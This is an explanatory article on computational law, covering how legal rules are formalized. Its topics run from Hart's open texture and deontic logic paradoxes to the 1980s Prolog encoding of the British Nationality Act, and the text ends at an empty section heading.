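# Computational law: making legal rules machine-readable, from symbolic logic to language models

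## What it means to turn a law into rules a machine can apply

Computational law is the field that puts legal rules into a form a computer can apply to the facts of a case. The rules may come from a statute, a regulation, a contract or a company's travel policy. In the best-known product, tax-return software, the user enters wages and dependants and the program works out the tax. Logicians began rewriting legal provisions in symbols in the 1950s. In the 1980s a group at Imperial College London turned a large part of a British statute into a working program, and governments including those of France and New Zealand have since tried something similar with their own legislation.

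Interest in machine-readable law has returned because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, are starting to do work that officials do, and the law has to bind that work too. Another reason, according to the OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026), is that AI may make it possible to translate legislation into executable form and maintain it at a scale that was hard to reach before.

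### Which parts of the law

A statute is a text that a legislature has enacted. Case law is the body of court decisions that later courts follow. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained the difference using two fathers taking their sons to church. One father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering. The other takes off his hat and tells his son to watch.

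A boy who learns to take off his hat by watching his father, rather than by being told the rule, has to work out which details matter. He may not know whether he must use his left hand or put the hat under the seat, as his father did, or whether he may put it back on once he is inside. A programmer who starts from case law has the same problem, since a judgment settles one dispute on one set of facts and often leaves open which of those facts mattered. Most formalization therefore starts from legislation. Wong (2020), in *Rules as code*, a guide for practitioners, considers a rule that a house may have 2.5 storeys of at most 8 metres each suitable for formalization, but not the judge-made principle that "equity must come with clean hands".

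Some rules in a statute direct conduct, and others define terms. A rule that directs conduct, called a norm, obliges, forbids or permits something. In *Law and Logic*, a survey of the field, Prakken and Sartor (2015) give the example of a ban on smoking on school premises. The rule that determines what counts as school premises is a definition. The difference matters to a programmer because only norms can be broken. The ban still stands after a pupil smokes in the corridor, so an encoding has to keep what ought to happen separate from what did happen. A definition only sorts things into those that fit and those that don't. In the Imperial College group's paper, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) observed that a substantial amount of statutory law is basically definitional. The British Nationality Act, which lays down who is a British citizen,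 is a good example.

Some rules fit neither description well. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, pointed to the rules for making contracts and wills, which give people a way to do something if they wish. A statute that lets a city council regulate smoking also confers a power, and the council can use it to add rules after a programmer has encoded the statute.

### From the text to an amount

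Suppose a town rents out garden plots under this rule:

> The yearly fee for a garden plot is 120 euros. A tenant over 65 with an income below 20,000 euros pays 40 euros.

Getting from these two sentences to a bill takes four steps: interpretation, encoding, classification and inference.

Interpretation comes first because the rule is less clear than it looks. "Over 65" could mean 66 or older, since people give their age in whole years, or it could mean past the 65th birthday. The text doesn't specify the date on which age is measured, whose income counts (the tenant's or the household's), for which year, or whether before or after tax. Lawyers could decide each of these points differently. Suppose the town's lawyer decides that a tenant is over 65 from the day after the 65th birthday, that age is measured on the day of application, and that income means the tenant's own income before tax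 in the previous calendar year.

Encoding comes next. Somebody rewrites the rule, as the lawyer understands it, in a form with an exact logical or computational meaning. The activity goes by the name of formalization, and its product is an encoding:

```
the fee of x for year y is 40 euros
    if x is a tenant
    and x applies after the 65th birthday of x
    and the income of x in year y - 1 is below 20,000 euros

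the fee of x for year y is 120 euros
    if x is a tenant
    and the fee of 40 euros does not apply to x
```

Logicians call a rule of the form "A if B and C" a Horn clause. Even here the programmer has made a small choice, because the town's text doesn't cover tenants who never hand in proof of income, and the program charges them 120 euros.

Anna, a tenant, turned 65 on 10 March 2026 and applies on 1 June 2026. In 2025 she drew a pension of 18,400 euros, and her son gave her 2,500 euros towards a new roof. Classification means deciding whether these facts fall under the terms of the rule. Her age can be worked out from the dates alone. Her income is harder to determine, because it is 20,900 euros if the gift counts as "income" and 18,400 euros if it doesn't.

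The last step is inference. If the gift doesn't count as income, Anna's income is below 20,000, both conditions hold and she pays 40 euros. If it does count, she pays 120. If the lawyer had read "over 65" as "66 or older", she would pay 120 this year whether or not the gift counted. The 80-euro difference therefore depends on how to read "over 65" and whether to count the gift, which are both decisions rather than calculations.

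In real cases, somebody must establish the facts before they can be classified, such as whether the son really paid for the roof or only lent the money. Prakken and Sartor treat this as a separate kind of reasoning, often involving probabilities. They also place classification under "interpretation in a broad sense", and the two do overlap in practice. If enough tenants receive similar help from their children, the town may issue a guideline that gifts from relatives are not income. The programmer then adds a rule to the encoding, and the clerk no longer has to decide the question.

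Someone still has to decide what counts as a "gift" and who counts as a "relative", and both are hard to decide when the case involves a son-in-law and a loan that nobody expects to be repaid. Sergot and colleagues describe the same problem in the nationality statute. Their program replaces each defined concept with the concepts in its definition until it reaches terms that the statute leaves undefined, and then it needs an answer from the user or some other source. In a well-drafted statute, those remaining terms are easy to apply, such as a date of birth.

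### Three levels of machine-readability

People who call a law "machine-readable" may mean quite different things. At the lowest level the computer holds the text and can search it. A search for "65" in the town's bylaws will turn up the garden rule, along with any street address that has a 65 in it. Marked-up text carries labels for its structure, so that a program can tell where a section begins, when it took effect and which other section it cites. (An open standard for such labels is the subject of COHUBICOL's *Akoma Ntoso*, a page by a research project on computational law.)

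Calculating Anna's fee takes executable rules, like the encoding above, and a program that runs them; search and markup aren't enough. Wong makes finer distinctions, with seven levels and many sublevels, but the step to execution matters most here. Only executable rules require someone to commit to an interpretation, whereas a scanned statute keeps all its unclear phrases. Language models are a partial exception because they can produce an answer from plain text, but they do so without a fixed encoding that a lawyer could inspect beforehand.

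According to the OECD, public authorities and software vendors now each translate the same legislation into code separately, with inconsistent results. An earlier OECD paper, *Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), described a remedy in which governments produce an official machine-consumable version during rulemaking, alongside the version for human readers. In the 2026 consultation, the ordinary text remains the legally binding source, so if the program's result for Anna conflicts with the text, the program is wrong.

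### Where the words give out

A legal text may fail to settle a case for several reasons, and each calls for a different response from whoever encodes it. Lawyers and programmers tend to lump these reasons together.

Ambiguity is the plainest. An expression is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings, and a little word like "and" is enough. Mark Pulsifer pleaded guilty to distributing at least 50 grams of methamphetamine and faced a minimum of 15 years in prison, as the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024) records. He asked for relief under a "safety valve" for defendants who do not have A, B and C, where the letters stand for three kinds of criminal record. That can mean

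- not A, and not B, and not C; or
- not (A and B and C).

The three records can be present or absent in eight combinations. Under the first formula, a defendant gets relief in only one of them, when none of the records is present. Under the second, a defendant gets relief in seven, every combination except the one with all three. Logic makes this difference clear but provides no basis for choosing between the formulas. SCOTUSblog's *Pulsifer v. United States* reports that the Court chose the first, stricter reading by six votes to three. Once someone with authority has chosen, this kind of problem is settled, and the programmer can write down the chosen formula.

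A vague word has no sharp boundary. "Tall" has more or less one meaning, yet whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall "has no absolute answer", according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness*. Setting a threshold removes the vagueness. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, suggest agreeing to call a man tall from 1.835 metres upwards. Legislators constantly set such thresholds, as in the garden rule, where 65 and 20,000 stand in for "old" and "poor". This creates some unfairness near the threshold, where an elderly tenant with 20,001 euros pays three times as much as a neighbour with 19,999.

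Open texture is harder to deal with, because nobody knows beforehand where to draw the line. A general term has open texture when its application to unforeseen cases is not fixed in advance. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea, which he called *Porosität der Begriffe* (the porosity of concepts) in German, in a 1945 paper on whether observation can ever conclusively verify a statement. He had heard Ludwig Wittgenstein present related ideas, and *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* traces one of his key examples closely to Wittgenstein's work. Waismann imagined a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new sort of radiation. No existing definition settles whether it is gold, and anyone who amends the definition will leave other unforeseen gaps.

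Shapiro and Roberts quote a less exotic case from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. "Mother" had never been a vague word, but once medicine made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it, the word's meaning did not settle which of them was the mother. Before then, a programmer could have encoded "mother" as a simple relation between a woman and a child without making a mistake.

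Discretion differs from all of these because the law deliberately leaves the choice to an official. Hart's example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* is a statute that lets an industry charge only a "fair rate" and leaves an administrative body to define it. Some rates are plainly extortionate and some are too low to keep a firm in business. Hart argued that between these extremes there is no uniquely correct answer, only reasonable compromises among conflicting interests. If a program sets the rate itself, it takes over a power that the legislature gave to the administrative body. The OECD therefore wants encodings to keep discretionary elements visible instead of silently turning them into fixed rules.

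Writers don't use these terms consistently. The encyclopedia entry classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity, and Shapiro and Roberts take no position on whether open texture is a kind of vagueness. For computational law, it matters more whether a drafter can remove the doubt in advance, and a drafter can't completely remove doubt that comes from open texture.

### No vehicles in the park

Hart brought the problem into legal theory with a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle. But what about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes? In Hart's 1958 article a general word has a "core of settled meaning" and around it a "penumbra of debatable cases". In the penumbra somebody has to decide, because the facts do not arrive with legal labels on them, and no deduction from the rule can supply the label. (Lon Fuller attacked the core as well: he asked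 about a working military truck that serves as a memorial, which, as Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, recounts, Fuller thought nobody could classify without consulting the purpose of the rule.)

Hart's examples are much more familiar than Waismann's, since roller skates were common in 1958. But by 1961 Hart had adopted Waismann's term and extended it to cover ordinary borderline cases as well as cases no one had foreseen. Psychologists have found evidence of the penumbra too. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and the same person may answer differently on different occasions.

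Hart argues in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* that a longer and more careful rule would solve the problem in a world with a finite number of features, if the legislator knew all of them and every way they could combine. Human legislators lack that knowledge, and their aims are also incomplete. When the council banned vehicles, it had decided that quiet matters more than letting cars in. It had not decided whether quiet matters more than the pleasure of a child in an electric toy car, because the question never came up. The drafters therefore had no intention about toy cars for a programmer to discover.

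Hart also described how people can pick some features of the plain case, declare them necessary and sufficient, and apply the rule to anything that has them. The legislator then settles future cases in advance, but "in the dark". An encoding can easily do the same. If a programmer defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, the code will run without errors but exclude electric wheelchairs from the park.

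The whole enterprise isn't hopeless, and Hart didn't think it was. People need rules they can apply to themselves without asking an official each time, and in large areas of life they have them. One example is the rule about which side of the road to drive on, where it matters a great deal that everyone knows the side and little which side the country picked. Statutes about ages, dates and amounts lie mostly in the core, and programmers have usually chosen to work on those.

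### What the computer can guarantee

Inference is the only one of the four steps that a computer can guarantee. Suppose everyone accepts a set of rules L as an adequate representation of the law and a set of statements F as an adequate representation of the facts. Then, according to Prakken and Sartor, a legal conclusion φ holds if L and F together logically entail φ. A program that checks or derives such consequences is called a solver, and a correct solver will always give every tenant with Anna's facts the same answer. Sergot and colleagues noted that in 1986 efficient solvers existed only for restricted forms of logic.

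Prakken and Sartor report that rule-based systems greatly reduced two major sources of error in processing social benefit applications: officials who did not know all the regulations and officials who could not keep track of complicated conditions. A solver has neither problem, but the guarantee depends on L and F being correct. If the lawyer misread "over 65", the solver will repeat the mistake for every tenant, whereas different clerks might have disagreed about what it meant.

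A computer can help check the encoding by searching for contradictions or running test cases, but it can't guarantee that the encoding matches the statute. A person has to judge that by reading both. Wong remarks that only a Python programmer who has also read the legislation could validate a New Zealand rebate rule written in Python. Interpretation and classification are even harder to guarantee. A program may well propose a good answer, but in Hart's penumbra neither a machine nor a judge can prove it correct. COHUBICOL gives the example of a scooter in the park. The court fines the rider only if it counts the scooter as a vehicle, and the structure of its reasoning is the same either way.

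A program can at least show which questions it has left undecided. When the nationality program reached a phrase that the statute does not define, such as "good character", it assumed that the condition was met and attached the condition to its answer: Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. In the same way, a program could give Anna's bill as 40 euros if the money for the roof is not income.

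## Symbolic logic and the logic of obligation, from 1951

The question in *Pulsifer* was whether "and" joins three conditions or lists three separate bars. A logician can put that question into symbols without knowing any law. Life insurers tried this early. *Symbolic Logic* (Allen, 1957) quotes a 1950 magazine report about mathematicians at Metropolitan, Aetna and other companies who used symbolic logic to analyse war clauses and the rules on which employees a group policy covers.

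Layman Allen, then a research fellow at Yale Law School, wanted lawyers to do this themselves. In his method, which he called systematic pulverization, the drafter breaks a provision into simple statements and chooses an explicit connective for each link between them: "and", "not", "if", "if and only if", or one of two kinds of "or".

### Eight readings of one section

Allen's main example is section 65 of the Uniform Sales Act, an American statute on the sale of goods. Under it a seller may cancel a sale when three conditions hold:

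- the buyer does not yet have the goods;
- the buyer has repudiated the contract, or has shown an inability to perform it, or has committed a material breach;
- the seller gives the buyer notice.

Suppose a workshop has 200 chairs ready, the buyer writes to refuse them, and the workshop cancels without giving notice. If the section means just "if", it doesn't settle this case, and the workshop can look for another rule that lets it cancel. If it means "if and only if" for the notice condition, the workshop had no right to cancel. The other two conditions are ambiguous in the same way, so the section has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible readings, and Allen wrote them all out.

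The legal maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius* (naming one thing excludes the others) supports the stricter reading, but Allen cited recent Illinois cases in which judges applied or rejected it as they saw fit. He preferred the plain "if" for section 65, partly because another section of the same act seemed to offer the seller a different route.

The word "unless" leaves a similar gap. "The fee is 120 euros unless the tenant is over 65" sets the fee for younger tenants. Most readers will infer that older tenants don't pay 120 euros, but strictly the sentence doesn't rule that out. Section 74 of the US tax code of 1954 avoided this gap. It counted prizes as income, with exceptions, and exempted a prize for scientific achievement "but only if" the winner had done nothing to enter the contest and owed no substantial future services. Allen condensed this section and part of another into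 a single "if and only if" statement and checked it against all 32 combinations of the five relevant facts.

"Or" has caused more expensive trouble. An English testator left the rest of his estate to "charitable or benevolent" objects that his executors would choose. English law allows executors such a choice only if every possible recipient is charitable. In 1944 the House of Lords held that "or" let the executors pick something benevolent but not charitable, so the gift failed. Allen's drafter would have had to choose between "and", "that is to say", "or but not both" and "or both", and either of the first two would have saved the will. (He kept an ordinary lower-case "or" for drafters who wanted to be ambiguous.)

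The method can also reveal missing steps. Jerome Hall, an authority on criminal law, had proposed an insanity rule under which the court decides whether mental disease left the defendant unable to understand the physical nature of the act, and whether it left him unable to realize that the act was morally wrong. Allen broke the proposal into its parts and found nothing that connected these findings to the verdict. If a defendant understood the act but couldn't see that it was wrong, Hall's text did not determine whether he had committed a crime.

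Settling every connective in section 65 does not remove open texture, because a court still has to decide what makes a breach "material". Allen accepted this. He thought lawyers could correct "ineptitude in drafting" but not the "necessary generality" of statutes. Drafters seem to have been slow to improve, since Allen and Engholm (1980), in *The Need for Clear Structure in 'Plain Language' Legal Drafting*, were still urging them to learn elementary logic.

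### Operators for "must" and "may"

Allen's method has another limit that matters more for norms. It treats "the seller may cancel" as a single block, without analyzing the "may" inside it. If a second provision contains the block "the seller must not cancel", propositional logic cannot detect the conflict, because it treats the two blocks as unrelated statements.

In 1951, the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright proposed a deontic logic, which has operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), Ernst Mally had attempted one in 1926, and Islamic thinkers had compared obligation with necessity by the tenth century, but von Wright was the central figure in making the subject a full branch of symbolic logic.

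O(p) means "it is obligatory that p". Permission and prohibition are defined in terms of obligation. Something is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory, and forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, so a ban on smoking is an obligation not to smoke. The standard system, a later and tidier version of von Wright's, adds three principles to ordinary propositional logic. In these principles, p → q means "if p then q" and is false only when p is true and q is false.

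- **O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)).** If "if p then q" is obligatory and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.
- **O(p) → not O(not p).** Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **If logic alone proves p, then O(p).** Every logical truth is obligatory. This sounds odd, since nobody has a duty to see to it that it either rains or doesn't, and logicians keep the principle mostly for mathematical convenience.

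The system deliberately lacks O(p) → p. Whatever is necessary is true, but people break obligations.

Logicians usually explain O with possible worlds, which are complete alternative ways things could be. Some of these worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory in our world holds there. O(p) is true if p holds in every acceptable world. However, the obligations we break are all fulfilled in the acceptable worlds, so those worlds are a poor guide to what should happen after a breach.

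### The letter and the neighbours

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross raised a simpler problem in 1941, ten years before von Wright's paper. Suppose a clerk must mail a letter.

```
1. mail → (mail or burn)          true by logic alone
2. O(mail → (mail or burn))       from 1: logical truths are obligatory
3. O(mail) → O(mail or burn)      from 2, by the first principle
4. O(mail)                        given
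5. O(mail or burn)                from 3 and 4
```

A clerk who burns the letter breaks the duty to mail it but can claim to have fulfilled the duty to mail or burn it. Some logicians accept line 5 and say it sounds wrong only because anyone who knew that the clerk must mail the letter would say that instead. Others reject the principle that whatever follows from an obligatory act is also obligatory. The paradox is fairly harmless in a program that reports breaches, because a clerk who neither mails nor burns the letter has also broken the original duty to mail it. But a program that counts fulfilled duties would count burning the letter as fulfilling one.

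Roderick Chisholm's paradox of 1963 did more damage. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. The four sentences are perfectly consistent, and none of them follows from the others. Here is the obvious encoding:

```
1. O(go)                          given
2. O(go → tell)                   given
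3. not go → O(not tell)           given
4. not go                         given
5. O(tell)                        from 1 and 2
6. O(not tell)                    from 3 and 4
7. not O(not tell)                from 5: nothing is both obligatory and forbidden
```

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. O stands outside the "if" in line 2 and inside it in line 3, so the encoder may try to give both conditionals the same form, but either change makes the altered line redundant. Moving O to the outside in line 3 gives O(not go → not tell), which follows from O(go). Jones goes in every acceptable world, so any statement that begins "if Jones doesn't go" is trivially true there. O(not go → tell) follows for the same reason, so Jones learns nothing about what to do if he stays at home. Moving O to the inside in line 2 gives go → O(tell), which follows from the fact that Jones doesn't go.

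Allowing conflicting duties doesn't help much either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, Jones would then have a duty to tell and a duty not to tell, although the story contains no such dilemma. In systems of this type, a single conflict also makes everything obligatory, because the two duties combine into a duty to bring about a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction.

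The duty not to tell is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that arises because Jones has broken another duty. Philosophers mostly discuss apologies and broken promises, but lawyers routinely deal with such obligations in the form of damages for breach of contract, interest on late payments, fines and prison sentences. Suppose a library borrower must return a book on time, must pay a fine if she doesn't, and returns it late. There is no contradiction this time, but the standard system yields a single duty to return the book on time *and* pay the fine for returning it late. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity.

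### Obligation under a condition

One response, dyadic deontic logic, treats "given p, q is obligatory", written O(q | p), as a basic expression instead of building it from O and "if". An early version by Bengt Hansson (1969) ranks worlds from better to worse, and O(q | p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds among those where p holds. In the best worlds overall, Jones goes and tells, but in the best of the worlds where he stays at home, he keeps quiet. Chisholm's four sentences can therefore all be true together, and none is redundant.

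This approach doesn't allow a step that lawyers need constantly, which is to infer an unconditional duty from a conditional one whose condition is met. Jones stays at home, and given that he stays at home he ought not to tell, but "Jones ought not to tell" doesn't follow, because an unconditional duty depends on the best worlds overall, not just the best of those in which he stays at home. A library program needs the same step to get from "fines are due on late books" and "this book is late" to "this borrower must pay".

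Allowing the step in every case has bad results. In James Forrester's 1984 example, a man named Doe must not kill his mother, but if he does kill her, he must do it gently. If the fact that Doe is going to kill her were enough, he would have a duty to kill her gently. Many logicians therefore allow the step only once the condition holds and nobody can change that. This works for a book that was due yesterday and for courts, which mostly deal with past events. It is less helpful to a company that asks what it will owe if it breaks a contract next month.

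In 2002, José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed separating ideal from actual obligations. If you have decided to break a promise, your ideal obligation is still to keep it and not apologise, but your actual obligation is to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that "ought" has the same meaning in both cases, and that the duties hold at different times. Dyadic logic also has its own contrary-to-duty paradoxes, which van der Torre and Tan have analysed.

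### Norms as pairs

A command such as "Close the door" is neither true nor false, so it is unclear what it means to negate a norm or to infer one norm from another. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen noticed this problem in the 1930s, but most deontic logicians carried on despite it. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre (2000) started from this problem in *Input/Output Logics*, which introduced input/output logic. In this logic, a norm is only a pair (a, x), where a is a situation and x is what the norm requires in it.

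The two explained the machinery in a short overview, Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?* Let A be the facts, G the set of norms, and Cn(A) everything that follows logically from A. The simplest operation is

```
out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))
```

The output consists of the requirement x from every norm whose condition a is among the facts or their consequences, together with whatever follows from those requirements. The facts themselves don't pass into the output, so if a cottage has a dog, it doesn't follow that it ought to have one.

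The cottage comes from an example by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot. Two norms apply to it:

```
(always, no fence and no dog)
(dog,    fence and warning sign)
```

Suppose the cottage has a dog. Both norms then apply, and the output requires both a fence and no fence. Makinson and van der Torre resolve this by looking for the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. The first pair is excluded because it requires that there be no dog. The other pair remains, so the owner must put up a fence and a warning sign, which is sensible if one takes the dog as given.

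Makinson and van der Torre acknowledged that their method's results depend on how the drafter divides the norms. If the general ban were split into two norms, "no fence" and "no dog", the method would still drop "no dog", but "no fence" would now conflict with "fence and warning sign", and the method wouldn't choose between them. This is a problem because legislators don't expect to change the law by splitting a sentence in two. Keeping the norms whole can also give bad results. If the general ban is the only norm, the presence of a dog cancels all of it, and the owner may put up any fence he likes. They considered splitting every norm automatically first, which would preserve the ban on fences in this simpler case, but remarked that it "looks suspiciously like hacking".

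Input/output logic has still found more use in computing than most deontic logics. Steen (2020) devised procedures that decide automatically whether something is obligatory under it, and researchers have used a logic derived from it to encode parts of the GDPR, the European data protection law. Reasoning about obligations after a violation, as in the example of the dog in the cottage, remains difficult. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, programmed the core rules but left this reasoning for later.

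### Who owes what to whom

O(p) doesn't specify who has the duty or who can complain if it is broken. The American law professor Wesley Hohfeld had worked out a scheme for this in the 1910s, in which every legal position one person holds corresponds to a position another person holds.

| One person has | The other person has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a claim | a duty | The landlord can claim the rent, and the tenant must pay it. |
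| a privilege | no claim | The tenant may paint the walls, and the landlord can't demand that she refrain. |
| a power | a liability | The landlord can end the lease by giving notice, and the tenant is exposed to that. |
| an immunity | a disability | If the law bars evictions in winter, the landlord can't end the lease then. |

Powers are easy to confuse with permissions, because drafters write "may" for both. The seller's "may" in section 65 is a power, since cancelling the sale changes what each side owes the other. A person can also have a power without permission to use it. An agent who sells his client's car against instructions may well make a valid sale and still be liable to the client. An encoder using only O and related operators can't easily express this. Allen returned to the problem and published a formalized version of Hohfeld's scheme with C. S. Saxon in 1986.

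Other logicians combined obligation with an operator for "this person brings it about that". A person can bring about a given outcome, bring about its opposite, or do neither. The norms can permit any combination of these three as long as they permit at least one, which leaves seven possible positions. Jones and Sergot (1992), in *Formal Specification of Security Requirements using the Theory of Normative Positions*, applied this analysis to computer security, to state precisely who may access what.

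### Do legal programs need any of this?

Sergot, a computer scientist at Imperial College, was the first author of the nationality program, which worked without deontic operators. In *Deontic logic in the representation of law* (1992), he and Andrew Jones, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, argued that many other programs would need them. They complained that researchers had reached no consensus on the matter, and thought that many had the wrong idea of deontic logic and paid too much attention to how statutes happen to be worded.

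The wording of a statute is a bad guide to whether it imposes an obligation. The British Nationality Act provides that certain people "shall be" British citizens, and nobody can break that provision. A library notice that books are due back after four weeks contains no "shall" or "must", but borrowers break it every day. Jones and Sergot's test was whether the encoder has to make explicit the difference between what ought to be the case and what is. *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (1995) and their earlier article both used the library regulations of Imperial College as an example. These regulations became a stock example, and van Kralingen (1999) used an extended version to demonstrate a method for designing legal knowledge systems.

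Definitional rules can express many of a library's regulations. "A borrower owes one euro for each day a book is late" works like the rule for the garden fee, and a program can calculate the amount without any operator. The encoder can also define a breach, so that "the book is late" implies "the borrower has violated rule 3". Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger gave this approach some support by showing independently that ordinary necessity and one extra symbol can replace the standard system's O. "It is obligatory that p" becomes "necessarily, if not p, then there is a violation". Robert Kowalski, another member of the Imperial College group, would treat prohibitions as constraints on what a program may do. All of these approaches do without O, but they still need some way to mark a breach, and Jones and Sergot asked only for deontic logic "in some form or other".

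So the dispute is narrower than it looks. A tax or benefits calculator can usually manage with definitions, because its users want an amount. A library fine is harder to encode. If the encoding contains only the rule that late borrowers owe a euro a day, it omits the duty to return the book, and the fine is indistinguishable from a rental fee. The program will still print the correct bill, but it can't show that a borrower must return the book even if she is happy to keep paying. A software agent that plans by such rules would keep the book as long as it was worth more than a euro a day.

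## The British Nationality Act as a logic program, 1983 to 1986

The Imperial College group wanted to test how well the programming language Prolog could express legislation. The British Nationality Act 1981 suited them because it contains few duties like the library borrower's. It was also fairly self-contained for a statute, and in the summer of 1983, half a year after it came into force, there was no case law on it to account for. The Act was controversial because it created several new classes of citizenship, and the group hoped that a precise version would clear up some of the argument.

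Fariba Sadri, a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages that July and August, without expert legal help. Sergot and colleagues put the whole encoding at about 500 rules. Most of what she left out concerned amendments to other acts, repeals, offences and decisions at the discretion of the Secretary of State. The group then spent much of the autumn trying to fit more of the Act into the computer, which could hold only a small part of it. By December, a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory could run about 150 rules on how people acquire British citizenship. The full set would have needed roughly 512 kilobytes, and by 1986 the group still hadn't moved it to a larger machine.

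### From conclusion to conditions

Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after commencement (1 January 1983 or later) is a British citizen if the father or mother is, at the time of the birth, a British citizen or "settled" in the country. A first encoding for a child with a British parent looks like this:

```
x is a British citizen
    if x was born in the UK on date y
    and y is on or after 1 January 1983
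    and x has a parent z
    and z is a British citizen on date y
```

This is a Horn clause, like the 40-euro rule for garden plots. A clause with no conditions states a fact, such as "William is the father of Peter". The programmer can express the "or" in the section without a separate symbol by writing another clause with the same conclusion and replacing "a British citizen" with "settled in the UK" in the last line.

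Prolog works through such clauses backwards. To prove a conclusion, it tries to prove the clause's conditions in order, treating each as a new conclusion to prove. If a clause fails, Prolog tries the next one with the same conclusion. The search ends at a fact, a calculation or a question to the user.

In the group's sample session, the user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The user enters that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983 and that William is his father. The program then has to prove that William was a British citizen when Peter was born. William was born in 1952, too early for section 1, but section 11 gave British citizenship to people who held the older citizenship of the United Kingdom and Colonies just before commencement and had the "right of abode" under the Immigration Act 1971. The user confirms both points, so Peter is a citizen. Typing "why"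 at any question shows the rule that depends on the answer, and typing "how" at the end shows the proof.

The right of abode depends on the 1971 Act, which the program did not contain. Sergot and colleagues suggested that a human expert or an encoding of that Act could supply the answer, and in the session the user supplies it by typing "yes".

### Later sections, earlier rules

The group had to revise the clause above because of section 1(3), which lets a child born in the UK register as a citizen if a parent later becomes British or settled, but only if the child is not already a citizen under subsection (1) or (2). The encoding therefore had to record the section under which somebody became a citizen, and the date. The group changed the conclusion to "x acquires British citizenship on date y by section 1(1)", and a separate rule made x a citizen from then on, unless x died, renounced citizenship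 or lost it by an official order. The Act doesn't specify the day on which a person becomes a citizen, so the group assumed it was the day of birth.

The rules about parents were harder to formalize. Under section 50(9), a woman is the mother of all her children but a man is the father of only his legitimate ones, which required a small correction. Under section 47, a child becomes legitimate if the parents marry after the birth, so whether a man is a child's parent can depend on the date. In every rule that mentioned parents, "z is a parent of x" therefore had to become "z is a parent of x on date y". Section 48, on children born after a parent's death, required further rules.

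Such changes were easy at first. Once there were hundreds of rules, Sergot and colleagues found it "largely a matter of luck" whether a change was minor or required restructuring, depending on how conveniently they had chosen their concepts early on. They admitted that this trial and error would be bad method in ordinary programming, where a programmer should derive the program from a specification. But an encoding of a statute is more like the specification itself, or like the axioms of a mathematical theory, which nobody can rigorously derive from something else. They saw no alternative to trial and error for legislation that already exists.

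### The abandoned baby

Statutes often give a general rule in one place and the exceptions in another. Section 11(2), for example, excludes certain people from the rule that made William a citizen. The program handled exceptions with negation as failure, which treats "not P" as true if every attempt to prove P fails. If the program couldn't prove that the exception covered William, it proceeded as if the exception didn't apply to him.

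The program relies on the closed world assumption, that anything not known to be true is false. The assumption is reasonable for a complete list of exceptions. It's riskier for a whole legal system because, as the group pointed out, finding all the provisions that bear on a case is notoriously difficult. If another statute also granted citizenship, a program that contained only this Act would wrongly classify some citizens as non-citizens.

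Section 1(2) caused a different problem. It covers a newborn found abandoned in the UK, who "unless the contrary is shown" counts as born there after commencement to a parent who was British or settled. An encoder might write the part about parents as follows:

```
x acquires British citizenship on date y by section 1(2)
    if x was found abandoned in the UK as a newborn on date y
    and ...
    and not [x was not born to a qualifying parent]
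```

The last line contains two negations. In ordinary logic they cancel out, and the baby would need a proven British or settled parent, which a foundling can hardly provide. Reading both as negation as failure doesn't help. Suppose nobody knows who the parents are:

```
x was born to a qualifying parent                  no proof, so it fails
x was not born to a qualifying parent              succeeds
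not [x was not born to a qualifying parent]        fails
```

The last condition fails, so the baby is not a citizen under section 1(2). This is the opposite of the rule's purpose, which is to cover babies whose parents are unknown. The outer "not" should mean that nobody has shown the contrary, while the inner one should mean that the contrary is actually true. Prolog could not express the second meaning.

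The group avoided this problem by describing "the contrary" in positive terms. A baby was born to no qualifying parent if z1 is the father, z2 is the mother, and neither qualified at the time of the birth. If either parent is unknown, the program can't prove this, so the baby is a citizen. For example, if the mother is found to be a tourist but the father is still unknown, the baby remains a citizen.

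The group still had to define "did not qualify". Listing every way of not being a citizen under the Act was possible in principle but impractical because there were far too many, so the program asked the user instead, after somebody had identified both parents. For the place and date of birth, the group could simply substitute "born outside the UK" for "not born in the UK" and "born before commencement" for "not born after commencement".

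Even then, the program has to withdraw its conclusion if somebody later identifies both parents and neither was British or settled. This reasoning is called nonmonotonic because adding a premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. If run again with the new facts, the program would find that the child had never acquired citizenship under section 1(2), not that the child lost it when the parents were identified. Sergot and colleagues found no provision for this case in the Act and suspected that the drafters had not thought of it.

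### What somebody would have been

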